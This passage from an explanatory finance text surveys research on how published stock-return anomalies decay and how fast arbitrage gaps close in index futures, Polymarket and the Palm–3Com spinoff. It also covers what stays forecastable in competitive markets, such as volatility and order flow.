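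Returns also stayed higher after publication for predictors concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. If the returns were only rewards for risk, the cost of trading against them shouldn't matter.

McLean and Pontiff also cite the larger falls among patterns that had earned more in the original studies, since traders should pursue the most profitable patterns first. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their regression places nearly all of the extra fall before publication. By their estimates, a pattern that earned 1.00 percent a month in the original study would earn 0.63 percent before publication and 0.45 percent after it, while one that earned 0.50 percent would earn 0.39 and then 0.22 percent. Both lose about 0.17 percentage points after publication. Early readers might have caused the stronger pattern's extra loss, but so might luck, which tends to be greatest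 in the most impressive results.

### How much of the fall was luck?

Journals prefer striking results, which owe more to luck than most results do. Economists call the resulting exaggeration publication bias. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) estimated the size of this bias from the strength of the original findings for 207 predictors.

They measured strength by the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. Researchers usually want a value of at least about 2. If no real patterns existed, it would take around 16,000 attempts to find a predictor with a t-statistic above 4, but 74 of the 207 predictors do exceed 4.

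Chen and Zimmermann's simplest model writes each t-statistic as t = θ + Z. Here θ is the value that the true average return would give, and Z is luck, which follows a bell curve with average zero and variance 1. Across all the ideas that researchers might try, θ also follows a bell curve with average zero, but with variance σ². The best estimate of the true value is then

E[θ | t] = [1 − 1/(1 + σ²)]·t.

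If σ is zero, every result is luck and the formula shrinks it to zero. A σ of about 3 fits the published t-statistics, which makes the bracketed term 0.9. A published t-statistic of 4 should therefore shrink to 3.6, so luck accounts for a tenth of it. More elaborate models from three research teams, including Chen and Zimmermann's, put the average exaggeration at 10 to 15 percent.

The timing of the decline suggests that publication bias explains only a small part of it. Returns in Chen and Zimmermann's dataset were about 25 percent lower three years after the original data ended, 40 percent lower after five years and 50 percent lower after ten. A predictor's return in one month is almost unrelated to its return three months later, so the effect of luck should wear off within months rather than years. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50 percent decline to publication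 bias and the other 38 to a real fall in expected returns.

For the pattern that began at $1.00, they would say that 88 cents was real and 50 cents of it survived, a loss of 43 percent. If all 26 cents of McLean and Pontiff's early fall was luck, then 74 cents was real and 42 cents survived, also a loss of 43 percent. The disagreement about luck therefore barely changes the estimated share of the real return that disappeared.

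These estimates apply to predictors that compare one share with another. Chen and Zimmermann suspect that luck plays a much larger role in forecasts of the whole market. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov repeated the tests of 21 variables that had seemed to forecast the market in real time, and the results for only ten were even in the same direction as before.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more emphasis on luck. They studied 72 patterns and found that the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, fell by 43 percent after publication. They then asked why some patterns faded more than others.

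The year of publication alone explained about 30 percent of the variation. A pattern's decline was about five percentage points larger for each year later it was published. This could mean that traders have become quicker to exploit research, or that researchers have run out of real patterns and begun to publish more accidental ones. Signs of overfitting, in which a rule fits accidents in the data it came from, explained another 15 percent. Patterns faded more if their formulas required more steps, or if their original success depended on a small number of observations. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a pattern explained almost none of the variation beyond this.

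Trading may still have had a large effect. If traders had halved every pattern's return, trading would explain the whole average fall but none of the differences between patterns. Falck and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have left out important measures of either kind.

They found that the decline began about a year and a half before publication, which they thought might be too fast for traders to have caused. But McLean and Pontiff found that drafts typically appeared online about a year before journal publication, and researchers often present their work even earlier, so some traders could have known about a pattern well before it was published.

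### Was publication the cause?

Even when returns really do fall after publication, competition may not be the cause. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists several changes that can look like the effect of competition, including changes in risk premiums, volatility and trading costs. Trading became much cheaper during the decades in which most of these studies appeared, so returns might have fallen even if nobody had published anything.

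McLean and Pontiff tried to rule this out by comparing predictors within the same month, which removes any change that affects them all equally. The estimated fall after publication was still 53 percent, but the estimated fall before publication rose to about 31 percent, so the additional fall after publication shrank from 32 percentage points to about 22.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published patterns with ones that a computer could find without any theory. They built about 29,000 ratios from company accounts. For each published pattern, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the years covered by the original study, and followed both into later years. On average, the published patterns kept 53 percent of their returns and the computer's patterns kept 51 percent.

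Some of the computer's patterns must have been real, because patterns found by luck alone would have had later returns of about zero on average. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the search with the letters of companies' ticker symbols, the abbreviations used on stock exchanges. Patterns such as "buy companies whose symbols begin with A and sell those whose symbols begin with Q" sometimes passed the test too, but their later returns averaged about zero.

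Journals had reported only a tiny fraction of the return patterns in company accounts, but the unreported patterns faded about as much as the published ones. Traders could have found them through their own searches. Many also resemble published patterns, so trading on the published ones would have weakened the unreported ones too. Or the market as a whole may have become harder to beat.

Another of Chen and colleagues' results points to a change in the whole market. They scaled each published predictor's return to 100 in its original study and estimated a general drop of about 60 after 2004. For predictors that the original authors had not explained by risk, they found no additional decline after the original data ended, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide a moderate one. McLean and Pontiff's data stopped in 2013, so they had far fewer years after 2004. The two studies therefore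 leave open how much of the decline publication caused and how much came from cheaper and faster trading.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 anomalies in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that publicity alone removes a pattern, since anyone can read the journals. They suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep national markets partly separate. They also conclude that the anomalies are mostly pricing errors, not accidents of the data.

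Patterns tend to be weaker abroad. Falck and colleagues tested the patterns they studied in eight foreign markets, mostly using data from 2002 to 2018. After they adjusted for the smaller number of shares in each market, the Sharpe ratios averaged about 40 percent of those in the original American studies. Jacobs and Müller compared returns before and after publication within each country, so their test can show no decline even for a pattern that is weaker abroad.

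If Cochrane's argument holds, patterns that reward risk should survive. Chen and colleagues read the original papers for 199 predictors and found that the researchers attributed 18 percent of them to risk and 59 percent to pricing errors, and gave no firm explanation for the rest. Returns on the risk-based predictors fell by 71 percent after the original data ended, compared with 42 percent for the others. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the fall in the risk-based group is too large to be explained by chance.

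They conclude that researchers either mistook pricing errors for risk or identified risks whose rewards don't last. Their result makes it harder to argue that these patterns are permanent rewards for risk. It doesn't solve the joint-hypothesis problem, because the return investors require for bearing a genuine risk can also fall.

### The histories of particular patterns

One well-known pattern has almost disappeared. When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, funds that track the index must buy its shares. Andrei Shleifer reported in 1986 that shares tended to rise when this happened, and Vijh and Wang (2022) describe his report as the start of a long series of similar findings.

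*The Disappearing Index Effect*, a working paper (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022), reports that the average abnormal return for companies joining the index was 3.4 percent in the 1980s, 7.6 percent in the 1990s and 0.8 percent over the most recent decade. The published version (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) gives 7.4 percent for the 1990s. It also reports that shares of companies leaving the index used to fall sharply, but that their average abnormal return between 2010 and 2020 was only 0.1 percent.

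The effect more than doubled in the decade after Shleifer's paper, then faded even as index funds, whose purchases should push the price up, were growing. In *The diminished effect of index rebalances*, Kappou (2018) found that after the financial crisis, traders could no longer earn an abnormal return by buying after the announcement and selling when the change took effect. She suggests that banks had become better at handling the funds' orders.

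Patterns in company accounts lasted longer. Chen and colleagues followed several that a computer search could have found in 1980, and grouped them with research on the same themes. The returns below come from buying companies where the accounting item had grown least, relative to various measures of company size and activity, and selling short those where it had grown most.

| Item in the accounts | Some research on the same theme | 1963–1980 | 1981–2004 | 2005–2022 |
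|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 2004, 2008 | 0.86% a month | 0.90% | 0.29% |
| Inventories | 1996, 2002 | 0.66% | 0.81% | 0.18% |
| Common stock | 1999, 2008 | 0.80% | 0.54% | 0.24% |
| Operating expenses | 1984, 1996 | 0.58% | 0.56% | 0.26% |

Anyone with a computer and company accounts could in principle have found the asset-growth pattern in 1980, but it remained at full strength for another quarter of a century. Chen and colleagues associate the operating-expenses pattern with research on earnings surprises (profits that differ from what investors expected). That research was in print by 1984 at the latest, but the pattern hardly weakened until after 2004. All four patterns then shrank by more than half, whether related research had been in print for at least twenty years or was only just appearing. This again suggests that something besides publication changed in the 2000s.

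A pattern can even strengthen after publication. In 1993 Jegadeesh and Titman reported momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing better than others. In 2001 they found that its returns had increased since their first paper. Two other patterns are the high returns of small companies and of companies with low prices relative to their accounting value. But William Schwert argued in 2003 that funds built on these two patterns had earned no abnormal return since the patterns were published.

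### Published patterns since 2005

Newer data show a steeper decline than McLean and Pontiff found. Chen and Welch analyzed about 200 published anomalies in *What Useful Alphas?* (July 2026). Across all American shares, the median anomaly earned 0.48 percent a month through 2005 and 0.19 percent afterwards.

Much of what remained came from the smallest companies. Chen and Welch removed them by keeping only shares that were among the 3,000 largest and within the top 90 percent of the market's total value. Among these shares, the median was 0.26 percent a month up to 2005 and 0.07 percent afterwards, which even small trading costs would wipe out.

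To judge how much of this was luck, they used a version of the formula that Chen and Zimmermann had applied to the original studies. If every anomaly had a true return of zero, the t-statistics of 200 anomalies would still differ by chance, with a variance of about 1. The share of a return that reflects a real difference between anomalies is therefore 1 − 1/Var(t). In Chen and Zimmermann's model of the original research, the variance was about 10, so this share was 90 percent. Among larger companies since 2005, the variance was 1.09 and the share was only 8 percent. The most successful anomaly had earned 0.66 percent a month, which the adjustment reduced to 0.06 percent.

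The returns may not be exactly zero. About 67 percent of the anomalies among larger companies had positive returns after 2005, whereas luck alone would produce 50 percent on average. A few good years could have raised many of these returns together, so this is only weak evidence of a small remaining return. Among all shares, roughly 80 percent of the anomalies still had positive returns.

Published patterns have usually shrunk without disappearing, often over decades. Large companies' stock prices now come close to what semi-strong efficiency predicts for this kind of public information, but it is much harder to say the same of the smallest companies, or of foreign markets where Jacobs and Müller found no reliable decline.

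Chen and Welch tested each anomaly separately, using it as the original researchers had described. They note that investors who combine many anomalies with machine learning, or change how much they invest in each over time, seem to recover some of the lost returns. They didn't test private data or unpublished methods. Investors have a reason to keep such methods secret if they work, so the patterns that economists can study are the ones most likely to have faded.

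## How fast mispricing closes, and what keeps it open

Published patterns in share returns took years or decades to fade. Pricing errors that anyone can see by comparing two prices often close much faster, sometimes within a few thousandths of a second. But some of these errors stay open for months, even after newspapers report them.

### Gaps that last milliseconds

Investors who want to bet on the S&P 500 can buy a futures contract on the index or a fund that tracks it, and the two should rise and fall together. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared the two prices from 2005 to 2011. Price changes were almost perfectly correlated over a minute but essentially uncorrelated over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to follow. Before it does, a fast enough trader can buy the fund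 at the old price and sell the futures contract at the new one.

Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The profit from a gap hardly changed, because faster trading doesn't alter how far the futures price jumps when news arrives. The first trader to act earns as much from a short gap as from a long one, so firms kept spending on speed. In 2010, a new $300 million cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

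This kind of trading is called latency arbitrage, and much of the profit comes at the expense of market makers. Suppose a market maker is offering the fund at $100.00 when news raises its value to $100.02. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses two cents a share nine times out of ten, even though it saw the news as early as anyone. Market makers recover these losses by charging other customers more. Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second or so instead, which would make firms compete on price and remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster.

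Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied these races using exchange messages, which also record the losers' failed attempts. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step a price can move by), but they estimated the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. In the version published by the Bank for International Settlements, each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. News keeps opening new gaps, but traders whose orders take longer than that to arrive can't profit from them.

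### Gaps in betting markets

Polymarket is an online exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Suppose one contract pays if Boston wins a basketball game and another pays if its opponent wins. Someone who buys both for a total of 97 cents gains three cents without risk, because one of the two will pay $1.

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for such gaps in 75 million snapshots of open orders for 173 NBA games. In 3,042 markets, they found only seven that a trader could have used, with a median life of 3.6 seconds. They checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so these gaps may have closed sooner, and they would have missed any that opened and closed between checks.

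Even these seven may be errors in the data. Polymarket automatically treats an offer to buy Boston at 40 cents as an offer to sell its opponent at 60 cents. The two contracts can therefore cost less than $1 together only if someone is offering to sell Boston for less than someone else is offering to pay, and the exchange should match those two offers immediately. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, rebuilt a week of Polymarket's order books from 308 million messages. The books for opposing contracts mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated inconsistencies, which they attributed to the data feed.

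Gaps between related contracts were more common. Suppose one contract pays $1 if Boston wins, and another pays $1 if its opponent wins or loses by one point. At least one must pay, and both do if Boston wins by one. Polymarket keeps separate order books for them, so only traders watching both prices keep the combined cost from falling to 99 cents.

Cheng and colleagues found 290 gaps of this kind. Nearly all appeared during play, mostly in the final minutes, when one basket can change the odds abruptly. The median gap during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1 percent. In 77 percent of cases, less than $100 worth of contracts was available at those prices. The average amount on offer was about 15 pairs, enough to earn roughly 15 cents. A trader who put up to $100 into each gap would have made $560 in total.

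An earlier study, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025), gives a very different impression. It examined all of Polymarket from April 2024 to April 2025, found gaps between the "yes" and "no" prices in 7,051 of 17,218 questions, and estimated that traders had made about $39.6 million from gaps of all kinds.

The researchers used the prices of completed trades rather than the offers available at each moment. If nobody traded a contract, they carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so the two prices that formed a gap may never have been available at the same time. When they estimated profits, they also counted purchases up to about an hour apart as one arbitrage. A person might buy Boston at 40 cents and, after Boston takes the lead, buy its opponent at 50 cents. That locks in 10 cents, but until the second purchase the person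 was betting on Boston.

Gebele and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or bought contracts and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion facility within about ten seconds. They found a total profit of $291,424 over the same twelve months. For the comparable category, price gaps among several outcomes of which only one can happen, Saguillo and colleagues had reported about $29 million, a hundred times as much.

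### When correcting an error ties up money

The conversion facility also affects which gaps stay open. Suppose three candidates are running for office, and "yes" contracts on them cost 30, 30 and 38 cents. Buying all three costs 98 cents and will pay $1 after the election, because one candidate must win. If the election is ten months away, the buyer may earn more by keeping the money in a bank.

The three "no" contracts will together pay $2, since two candidates must lose. If they cost $1.98, the trader can buy the set and exchange it with Polymarket for $2 immediately, without waiting for the election, and then use the money again. Polymarket offers no such exchange for "yes" contracts.

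In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps where the "yes" contracts were too cheap and only 36 where the "no" contracts were. Data from before the facility existed showed no such imbalance. Polymarket also set prices differently then, so the comparison can't prove that the facility caused the change, but it fits the explanation well.

Of the 624 gaps whose duration they analyzed, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes. Traders on the same exchange closed the rest in a median of 16 seconds for "yes" contracts and 8 seconds for "no" contracts, though only five of the gaps were in "no" contracts.

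The typical profit from a conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about eight cents by early 2026. More competition could explain the fall, but the mix of markets also changed. In the index products, by contrast, competition had made price gaps close faster without reducing the profit from each one.

### Prices that are hard to bet against

Anyone with money can buy to help correct a price that is too low, but correcting one that is too high requires owners to sell or someone to borrow shares and sell them short. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) showed how an obstacle to short selling can leave returns predictable. Under New York Stock Exchange rules at the time, whoever lent the shares kept the cash from the short sale and paid the short seller no interest on it.

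Suppose shares with a certain level of risk should return 10 percent a year, but one of them is overpriced at $100 and will return only 4 percent on average. A short seller hands the $100 from the sale to the lender, gets it back without interest a year later, and then needs $104 on average to replace the share and any dividends. The short seller therefore loses $4 on average. If the short seller could have invested the $100 at 10 percent, the trade would have gained $6 on average.

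Short sellers therefore had no reason to correct the price of any share whose expected return lay between zero and the fair rate, even if everyone could forecast that it would do worse than similar shares. Owners who noticed could still sell and buy something better, but the share would then belong to people who disagreed or hadn't noticed, and they would set its price.

The best-known case of an overpriced share that traders struggled to sell short is Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. Its owner, a profitable network-equipment company called 3Com, sold about 5 percent of Palm's shares to the public on March 2, 2000. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

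Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06. At that price, the Palm shares attached to each 3Com share were worth $145. 3Com also had other businesses and more than $10 a share in cash and securities, yet its shares cost only $81.81. The two prices implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth minus $22 billion.

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, note that the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted for months. They looked for similar cases between 1996 and 2000 and found 18 companies that had sold part of a subsidiary after announcing that they would give the rest to their own shareholders. In six of these cases, the stock market valued the parent at clearly less than its stake in the subsidiary.

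The obvious trade was to buy one 3Com share, sell 1.525 Palm shares short, and keep the $63 difference. When 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the trader could return them to the lender and still own the rest of 3Com. But Palm shares were very expensive to borrow, when traders could find any at all. Lamont and Thaler point out that this explains why traders didn't push Palm's price down, but not why anyone paid $95 for a Palm share when buying 3Com was a cheaper way to get one. They argue that some buyers must also have been irrational or badly informed, or have wanted Palm shares for some other reason.

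Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) disagree in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*. The owner of a Palm share could lend it to short sellers for a fee, while 3Com could not legally lend the Palm shares it still held. The shares that could earn fees were therefore worth more than the ones 3Com held. In a large broker's records, the fee was about 25 percent a year from April 10 to May 9 and about 50 percent after that. 3Com could also cancel the planned spinoff, which depended on a favorable tax ruling.

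A rough calculation suggests that the fees explain much of the gap but not all of it. At 50 percent a year, nine months of fees on a $95 share come to about $36, so a share that can't be lent would be worth about $59. Dividing 3Com's price by 1.525 gives at most $54 for each Palm share inside it, even if the rest of the company was worthless. Doubts about the plan would have to explain the remaining gap. Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge that somebody had to hold Palm shares without lending them out, and suggest that this could be rational for investors who thought 3Com was likely to cancel the plan.

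### A correct trade that closes at a loss

Even when short selling is easy, noise traders who have pushed a price too high or too low may push it further before it comes back. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues modeled this risk in 1990 with two assets that pay identical dividends. Noise traders' changing moods move the price of one. Other investors know what it is worth, but they may have to sell before the price recovers, so they trade cautiously and the two prices stay apart.

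Closed-end funds, investment companies whose shares trade on an exchange, are a common example. Their shares often sell for noticeably more or less than the value of the assets the funds hold. Suppose a fund holds $100 of assets per share, and its shares sell for $90. In one year it will close and pay its shareholders the full value of the assets.

A manager with $200,000 of clients' money buys 10,000 fund shares for $900,000 and sells short $1 million of the assets the fund owns. If these assets rise or fall, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. Leaving aside interest and fees, the trade is certain to make $100,000 by the end of the year. In this example the assets keep their value, but after six months noise traders have become gloomier about the fund.

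| | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fund share | $90 | $80 | $100 |
| Assets per fund share | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Manager's cash, including the short-sale proceeds | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Value of the fund shares | $900,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of closing the short sale | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Clients' money | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

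At six months the trade is more attractive than ever, since it will gain $200,000 by the end of the year. But the clients have lost half their money, and they can't easily tell a manager who is right but early from one who is wrong. If they withdraw the rest, the manager must sell the fund shares at $80 and buy back the assets at $100. The clients receive $100,000 instead of the $300,000 they would have had by waiting. A broker who demands more collateral can force the same result.

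In 1997, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny based a theory of the limits of arbitrage on this problem. The specialists who correct prices mostly use other people's money, and investors tend to withdraw it when prices are furthest from value. The specialists then have to sell, which can push prices even further away. Specialists who foresee this put less into the trade from the start, so mispricing can persist even if nobody ever has to sell.

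Trades like the one on Palm and 3Com carried this risk too. Cherkes and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 84 cases in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30 percent of the cases, the prices never came into line, for instance because the parent canceled its plan or another company took over the parent or the subsidiary. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford also warned that the path to convergence could be "long and bumpy" and force traders to give up early.

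### Being right and making money

Lamont and Thaler separate the claim that traders can't easily earn abnormal returns from the claim that prices are right. People often treat the two as a single claim, which they call market efficiency. If short selling were impossible, a share could cost many times its value and nobody could profit from knowing it was overpriced. Lamont and Thaler call this "market efficiency with very wrong prices."

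The size of a pricing error is therefore a poor guide to how much a trader can make from it. Fast traders earn billions of dollars a year from gaps of a fraction of a cent that close almost at once. The $22 billion discrepancy at 3Com lasted for months, but Lamont and Thaler found no exploitable arbitrage in it after counting the cost of selling Palm short.

Predicting the correction was easier than profiting from it. In March 2000, Palm traded at $95, and 3Com planned to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Those figures implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion, so anyone could predict that it would turn out to be worth more if the plan went ahead. 3Com handed over the Palm shares in July, and a day later the rest of the company had a market value of about $5 billion. The forecast was correct, and making it public wasn't enough to stop it from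 working. Competition can remove an error only if someone can profit from trading against it, after paying to borrow the shares and waiting for the price to correct.

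## What stays forecastable in a competitive market

Traders compete away a forecast only if they can profit by buying or selling the thing being forecast. Someone who expects a share to rise can buy it, which raises its price. Other traders may expect the share to swing widely next week, or a pension fund to keep buying it. Trading on those forecasts will move some price, but the swings and the fund's purchases will still happen. Much about a competitive market therefore stays forecastable. Returns over several years are also partly forecastable, possibly because of risk premiums.

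### Volatility

Large price moves tend to follow large ones, in either direction. Economists describe this with GARCH models, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which means roughly that the variance changes over time and depends on its own past. Robert Engle published the original version in 1982 and Tim Bollerslev generalized it in 1986. The most common form is

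σ²(t+1) = ω + α·r(t)² + β·σ²(t).

Here r(t) is the percentage return on day t minus the average return, and σ²(t) is the model's variance forecast for that day. Researchers estimate the constants ω, α and β from past returns. If α and β sum to less than 1, the variance has a long-run average of ω/(1 − α − β).

Suppose ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90. The long-run variance is 0.02/(1 − 0.08 − 0.90) = 1, so the share typically moves by about 1 percent a day. Now suppose it moves by 4 percent in one day after a period of normal volatility. The forecast variance for the next day is 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.2, or a volatility of about 1.5 percent. The excess over the long-run variance then shrinks by 2 percent a day on average, so it takes about 34 trading days to halve.

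Because the formula squares the return, a 4 percent fall and a 4 percent rise give the same forecast. The forecast contains no information about the direction of the next move, so the price can still be a martingale.

Traders can bet on volatility with options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell it. Suppose a share now costs $100 and a call lets its owner buy it for $100 in 25 trading days. The owner gains if the share rises above $100 but loses only the cost of the option if it falls, so wider swings make the option more valuable.

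Leaving aside interest and risk premiums, this call is worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the share's price change over those 25 days. If daily volatility stays at 1 percent, that standard deviation is $5 and the call is worth about $2. After the 4 percent move, the GARCH forecasts imply a standard deviation of about $7, and the call is worth about $2.80. Anyone who could still buy it for $2 would gain 80 cents on average, so traders bid it up to about $2.80.

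Once the option's price reflects the volatility forecast, traders can no longer profit from the forecast. The share price will still swing as widely as expected, because buying options doesn't remove the causes of the swings. Volatility is like the predictable spot price of wheat in Samuelson's theory, and the option is like the futures contract.

The separation isn't perfect. Firms that sell options usually protect themselves by trading the share, which can dampen or amplify its swings. Options also tend to cost more than later volatility would justify. The usual explanation is that sellers charge a risk premium because they lose most in a crash.

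Actual volatility persists for longer than the GARCH example suggests. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) describes it as having long memory, which means that its correlation with its own past fades too slowly to have a typical time scale. News alone doesn't seem to explain all the swings. A heavily traded company might appear in the news every few hours, but its shares make around ten unusually large one-minute jumps a day, most of them without any identifiable news.

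Another cause is liquidity, or how much people can trade without moving the price far. Mike and Farmer (2007), in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*, simulated a market using only statistics on how traders place and cancel orders. The simulation reproduced how often price moves of each size occurred for shares with low volatility and small minimum price steps, but it did poorly for other shares.

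### Orders that are easier to predict than prices

On an electronic exchange, a market order trades immediately at the best available price. A limit order is an offer to trade at a stated price, open for others to accept. Lillo and Farmer, in *The long memory of the efficient market*, examined about 9 million market orders for 20 large companies on the London Stock Exchange from 1999 to 2002. They recorded each purchase as +1 and each sale as −1, then measured the correlation between each sign and the sign τ orders later.

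The correlation fell roughly in proportion to 1/τ^0.6, so making the lag τ ten times longer reduced it only to a quarter. In Vodafone's shares it remained positive for about ten trading days, so a purchase today made purchases slightly more likely two weeks later. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and his co-authors independently found the same kind of persistence in Paris.

A single order from two weeks ago is weak evidence of whether the next order will be a purchase or a sale, but the last fifty or so orders together can be informative. Lillo and Farmer combined them into a forecast that ranged from about −1 (certain to be a sale) to +1 (certain to be a purchase). When the forecast was 0.5, the next order was a purchase 75 percent of the time.

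Purchases push prices up on average, so predictable purchases would produce predictable price rises if the amount each order moved the price depended only on the order's size. To see how large the effect would be, Lillo and Farmer applied this rule to the real sequence of Vodafone orders. The resulting artificial price had long-lasting trends, but the moves the same orders caused in the real price were almost uncorrelated beyond about ten orders.

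A small model shows how this can happen. Bouchaud and colleagues adapt it from one that Madhavan, Richardson and Roomans published in 1997. Only the surprising part of an order moves the price:

price change = θ·[ε(n) − ρ·ε(n−1)] + news.

Here ε(n) is the sign of order n, θ sets the size of the effect, and ρ is the correlation between one sign and the next. Suppose ρ is 0.5, θ is 2 cents, and the last order was a purchase. The next order has a 75 percent chance of being a purchase, which would raise the price by 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 cent, and a 25 percent chance of being a sale, which would lower it by 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 cents. The expected change is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, much as in the coin example, where likely small gains balanced an unlikely large loss.

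Researchers have disagreed about what produces this balance in real markets. Lillo and Farmer proposed that liquidity adjusts to offset expected orders. When purchases are likely, more shares are on offer relative to the size of each purchase, so each purchase is less likely to use up the best offer and move the price. In one stock they examined closely, orders that matched a strong forecast moved the price 48 percent of the time, while orders that contradicted it did so 61 percent of the time. When the forecast was near zero, the figures were 58 and 56 percent.

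These differences help offset the predictability of orders, but they are too small to cancel it. At odds of three to one, an unexpected order would have to move the price three times as far as an expected one. A ratio of 61 to 48 makes the average move only about 1.3 times as large, assuming the moves are equally big when the price does move. Lillo and Farmer acknowledged that they had not shown the effect to be sufficient.

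The Paris researchers instead emphasized limit orders. They argued that a purchase attracts new offers to sell, which push the price back before the next market order arrives. Lillo and Farmer confirmed that limit orders tend to work against market orders in this way. But they found that the average price change between one market order and the next was close to zero, and that the moves caused by market orders alone were already nearly uncorrelated. They concluded that such reversals contributed little.

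Members of both groups later wrote the 2008 review together, which narrows their disagreement. In one description, each order's effect on the price fades as other traders respond. In the other, the effect is permanent but smaller for expected orders. Bouchaud and colleagues report that the two are mathematically equivalent if market makers forecast the next order's sign as a weighted sum of past signs. For the correlation found in London, an order's effect should fade in proportion to 1/τ^0.2, where τ is the number of trades since the order, leaving about a quarter of it after 1,000 trades. Prices would trend if the effect faded more slowly and tend to reverse if it faded faster, and fast traders could exploit either pattern.

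### Why the orders persist

A fund that wants to buy ten million shares rarely finds that many for sale, and announcing its plan would drive up the price. So it splits the purchase into many small orders, as Kyle's insider does. Bouchaud and colleagues cite studies in which about a third of institutional trades, by value, took more than a week to complete.

Lillo, Mike and Farmer showed in *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand* that order splitting alone can produce the persistence. In their model, several orders are in progress at once. At each step, one order chosen at random trades a single unit. When an order is finished, a new one with a random sign and size replaces it. The probability that an order has L units is proportional to 1/L^(α+1), so most orders are small but a few are very large.

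1. A long order produces more trades than a short one. The chance that a randomly chosen trade belongs to an order of length L is therefore proportional to L × 1/L^(α+1), or 1/L^α.
2. Two trades τ steps apart have related signs only if they belong to the same large order, which must then have at least roughly τ units.
3. Adding up 1/L^α over all lengths greater than τ gives a total proportional to 1/τ^(α−1).

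The correlation between signs should therefore fall with an exponent of γ = α − 1. If α is 1.5, γ is 0.5, close to the values measured in London.

Testing this properly requires knowing who placed each order. *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2023) uses nine years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records, with anonymous codes that identify individual traders. It classifies traders as order splitters if their runs of purchases or sales were too long to have come from coin tosses. Typically, about 25 percent of the traders in a share were splitters, and they placed about 80 percent of the market orders.

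Sato and Kanazawa then measured α from the splitters' runs and γ from the sequence of all market orders. The measured values closely matched the formula. Sato and Kanazawa had used the same model to correct γ for a statistical bias, so the match is less independent than it looks, but they report that the uncorrected estimates were also consistent with the model.

Persistence could also come from herding, in which traders imitate one another. The classification in Tokyo can't rule this out, because an imitator could also produce long runs. London data on AstraZeneca's shares provide a more direct test. Orders placed through the same exchange member stayed correlated over long periods, while the correlation between orders from different members quickly fell to zero. Bouchaud and colleagues therefore consider order splitting the main cause.

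A fund whose purchases are predictable keeps buying because it still wants the shares, but it has a reason to hide its plan and keep each order small. According to *Behind the price* (Barucca and Lillo, 2017), investors who split a large order adjust the size of the pieces to limit their effect on the price, and do so more strongly as the order proceeds. Market makers who expect more purchases take them into account when they set prices, and those who fail to do so lose money to the rest. The price can therefore be hard to predict even when the participants are quite predictable.

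### Relations that arbitrage enforces

Competition makes some things more predictable. An example is put-call parity, which connects the price of a share with the prices of a call and a put on it. Both options must have the same strike price, K, at which their owners may trade the share, and the same expiry date, the only day on which they can do so. If the share pays no dividend before then,

C − P = S − K/(1+r)^T,

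where C, P and S are the prices of the call, the put and the share, r is the yearly interest rate, and T is the number of years until expiry.

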